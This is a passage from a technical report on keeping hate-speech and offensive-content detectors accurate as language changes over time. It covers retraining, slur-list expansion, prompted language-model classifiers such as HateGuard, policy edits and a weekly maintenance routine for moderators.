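The effect on the average score would be tiny in ordinary months. Further pretraining on news comments from all months cut BERT's perplexity on the political comments from 19.5 to 8.4, a fall in surprise of about 0.85 per hidden word piece. Using comments from the right month cut surprise by only another 0.01 on average, and by about 0.08 for proper names. An operator who uses a ready-made language model should therefore adapt it to the site's own language before trying to match the month. These data end in February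 2020, so they do not show how large the effect would have been during the pandemic.

In one of the Italian tests by Florio and colleagues, training on about 2,000 recent tweets worked as well as training on 11,000 older ones. But a neural network trained only on the latest batch can lose what it learned from earlier batches. In *Lifelong Learning of Hate Speech Classification on Social Media*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2021) object to the common assumption that the dataset and the classes are fixed, and call for classifiers that adapt continuously as topics change. Lifelong learning methods add new knowledge while trying to preserve the old. A detector updated this way should still recognize last year's slurs when this year's labeled posts contain none of them.

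### Updating words instead of labels

If new words cause most of the trouble, it might be enough to give an old classifier information about which words have changed. McGillivray and colleagues tried this with a support vector machine trained on 13,240 labelled tweets from 2019. They compared unlabelled tweets from 2019 and 2020 to calculate how much each word's meaning had changed and how much more often it occurred in negative tweets. They gave the classifier the largest of these changes in each tweet as additional inputs. The task was to find offensive tweets, a broader category than hate speech.

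On 3,887 tweets from 2020, the average F1 was 0.91, compared with 0.90 for an earlier system trained on the same labels. The earlier system also reached 0.91 when trained on 2020 tweets. McGillivray and colleagues conclude that a classifier can do well without the most recent training data.

A difference of 0.01 suggests that language change had little effect. The new system also added a measure of word length and dropped the earlier system's sentiment scores, so the time-dependent inputs may not explain any of the gain. The researchers also set aside 9,915 labelled tweets from 2020 for development, which an operator without recent labels could not do.

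In their error analysis, two annotators agreed on the cause of 178 of the classifier's mistakes. In 96 of them, the classifier had flagged a harmless tweet because it contained a word that can be offensive. Only 20 were offensive tweets with a word missing from the list. A longer list might have fixed those 20, but it could also have caused more false positives.

*Evolving Hate Speech Online* describes a way to extend such a list automatically. The method starts with 749 words from six published lists of hateful and offensive language. An embedding model trained on social media posts then finds words that occur in similar contexts. Any word with a similarity of at least 0.75 to a listed word becomes a candidate. People checked every candidate and rejected 36%.

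One bad starting word can cause several bad additions. For example, one published list includes "India" as a slur, and the words used in the most similar contexts are the names of other countries. The researchers therefore removed words like "India" before they began.

They report that the accuracy of models from an older study fell from 90% to 76% on newer posts, while their combination of BERT and the updated list reached up to 95%. Neither figure measures the benefit of updating very well. The drop comes from comparing different sets of posts, which may differ in their share of hate speech. The test sets also include tweets from 2016 and 2017, which cannot contain slurs coined after 2020.

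The operator of an anomaly detector could use the same list to protect its baseline, either by leaving out recent posts that contain a listed slur or by having someone read them first. Reading a sample is safer, because leaving out every such post would also exclude friendly uses of reclaimed slurs, and the detector would then flag the people who use them that way.

### Prompts and written policies

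An operator can update a detector built on a prompted language model by changing the instructions, without retraining the model. Vishwamitra, Guo and colleagues (2023) describe such a system, HateGuard, in *Moderating New Waves of Online Hate with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. It prompts a language model to reason in steps about whether a post is hateful, and it updates the prompt with newly identified targets and derogatory terms, such as the pandemic insult "maskhole". They argue that collecting labels and retraining a classifier takes months, which is too slow for a sudden wave of hate.

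The researchers collected tweets about the pandemic, the 2021 attack on the US Capitol and the 2022 Russian invasion of Ukraine, and had people label 4,000 of them. HateGuard's accuracy was 10.59% to 88% higher than that of existing models. In the last quarter of each wave, its advantage over the comparison systems was 6.52% to 71.93%. These ranges are wide because some of the competitors were weak, so the lower ends are more useful.

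The test was also easier than live moderation. Vishwamitra and colleagues found the tweets by searching for hashtags such as #ChinaVirus, and 41% of the labelled tweets were hateful. In another test, HateGuard flagged all the hateful posts in a real-world collection, but a program that flags every post would do the same. And a language model available in 2023 could have been trained on text about the pandemic, which may have helped it classify those tweets, along with the updated prompt.

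Unlike a list of new terms, a written policy gives the model the platform's definition of forbidden speech, so changing it can correct labelling drift. If the platform decides to permit an insult it used to remove, the operator can rewrite one sentence and apply the new rule the same day. A supervised classifier would need new labels, and an anomaly detector has no rule to edit because its score depends only on how unusual the text is.

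The model may apply the edit more broadly than the operator intended. In the 2026 experiment by Chance and Chang, an instruction that allowed reclaimed slurs also lowered ShieldGemma's scores for derogatory uses. The operator should test each edit on posts that the new rule permits and on similar posts that it still forbids.

A policy edit also does little about unknown words. A rule against ethnic slurs does not help a model that has never seen a particular slur and cannot work out its meaning from the rest of the post. Someone has to find the word and add it to the prompt with an explanation, so the operator still needs the lists of newly frequent words and the unlabelled samples described in the previous section.

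Adding new terms to the detector does not correct an outdated rule, such as a ban on an insult that the platform now permits.

An operator can combine the two systems by using an anomaly detector to select unusual posts and a prompted model to judge them under the current policy. The prompted model can clear the questions about masks, but it can't catch hateful posts written in ordinary words because the anomaly detector never passes them on.

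### A maintenance routine

The German newspaper received about 2,950 comments a week, of which its moderators accepted about 2,760. With a target false-alarm rate of 1%, an anomaly detector would wrongly flag about 28 accepted comments a week. The routine below uses that volume.

1. **Monitor the alerts every week.** Count the alerts that moderators clear. Gama and colleagues describe control charts with a warning limit at two standard deviations and an action limit at three. Here those limits are about 38 and 43 false alarms. In April 2020, at the invented rate of 8%, there would have been about 220.
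2. **Monitor the misses every month.** Label a random sample of comments that the detector did not flag, and read the user complaints. Have moderators relabel some old comments as well, because neither the alerts nor the scores can reveal a change in their standards.
3. **Find the cause before updating.** A warning calls for more labels, and a count above the action limit calls for a decision. If a harmless topic is responsible, refit the baseline on vetted comments. If abuse has increased, leave the baseline alone and assign more moderators. If the rules have changed, relabel the test comments and then update the policy or the classifier.
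4. **Test the new version before release.** Run both versions on the same recent comments, with each threshold set for the same false alarm rate. Then run them on a fixed archive of hateful comments from earlier years. If the new version misses 20 that the old one catches, and catches only 5 that the old one misses, chance is an unlikely explanation (about 0.4%), and the new baseline has probably absorbed some abuse. Check the false alarm rate for each dialect group too.
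5. **Compare it with the first version as well as the last.** A loss of two percentage points of recall could pass as sampling error in any one update, but twelve such losses add up to 24 points.
6. **Keep the old version ready.** Store its baseline, embedding model, word list and threshold together, because a threshold from one version means nothing for the scores of another. Go back if false alarms exceed the action limit after the release, or if a known slur disappears from the alerts while users still report it. If abuse has entered the baseline, return to the last version from before the campaign began and refit it without those comments. The old false alarms will come back in the meantime, so moderators need to know about the switch in advance.
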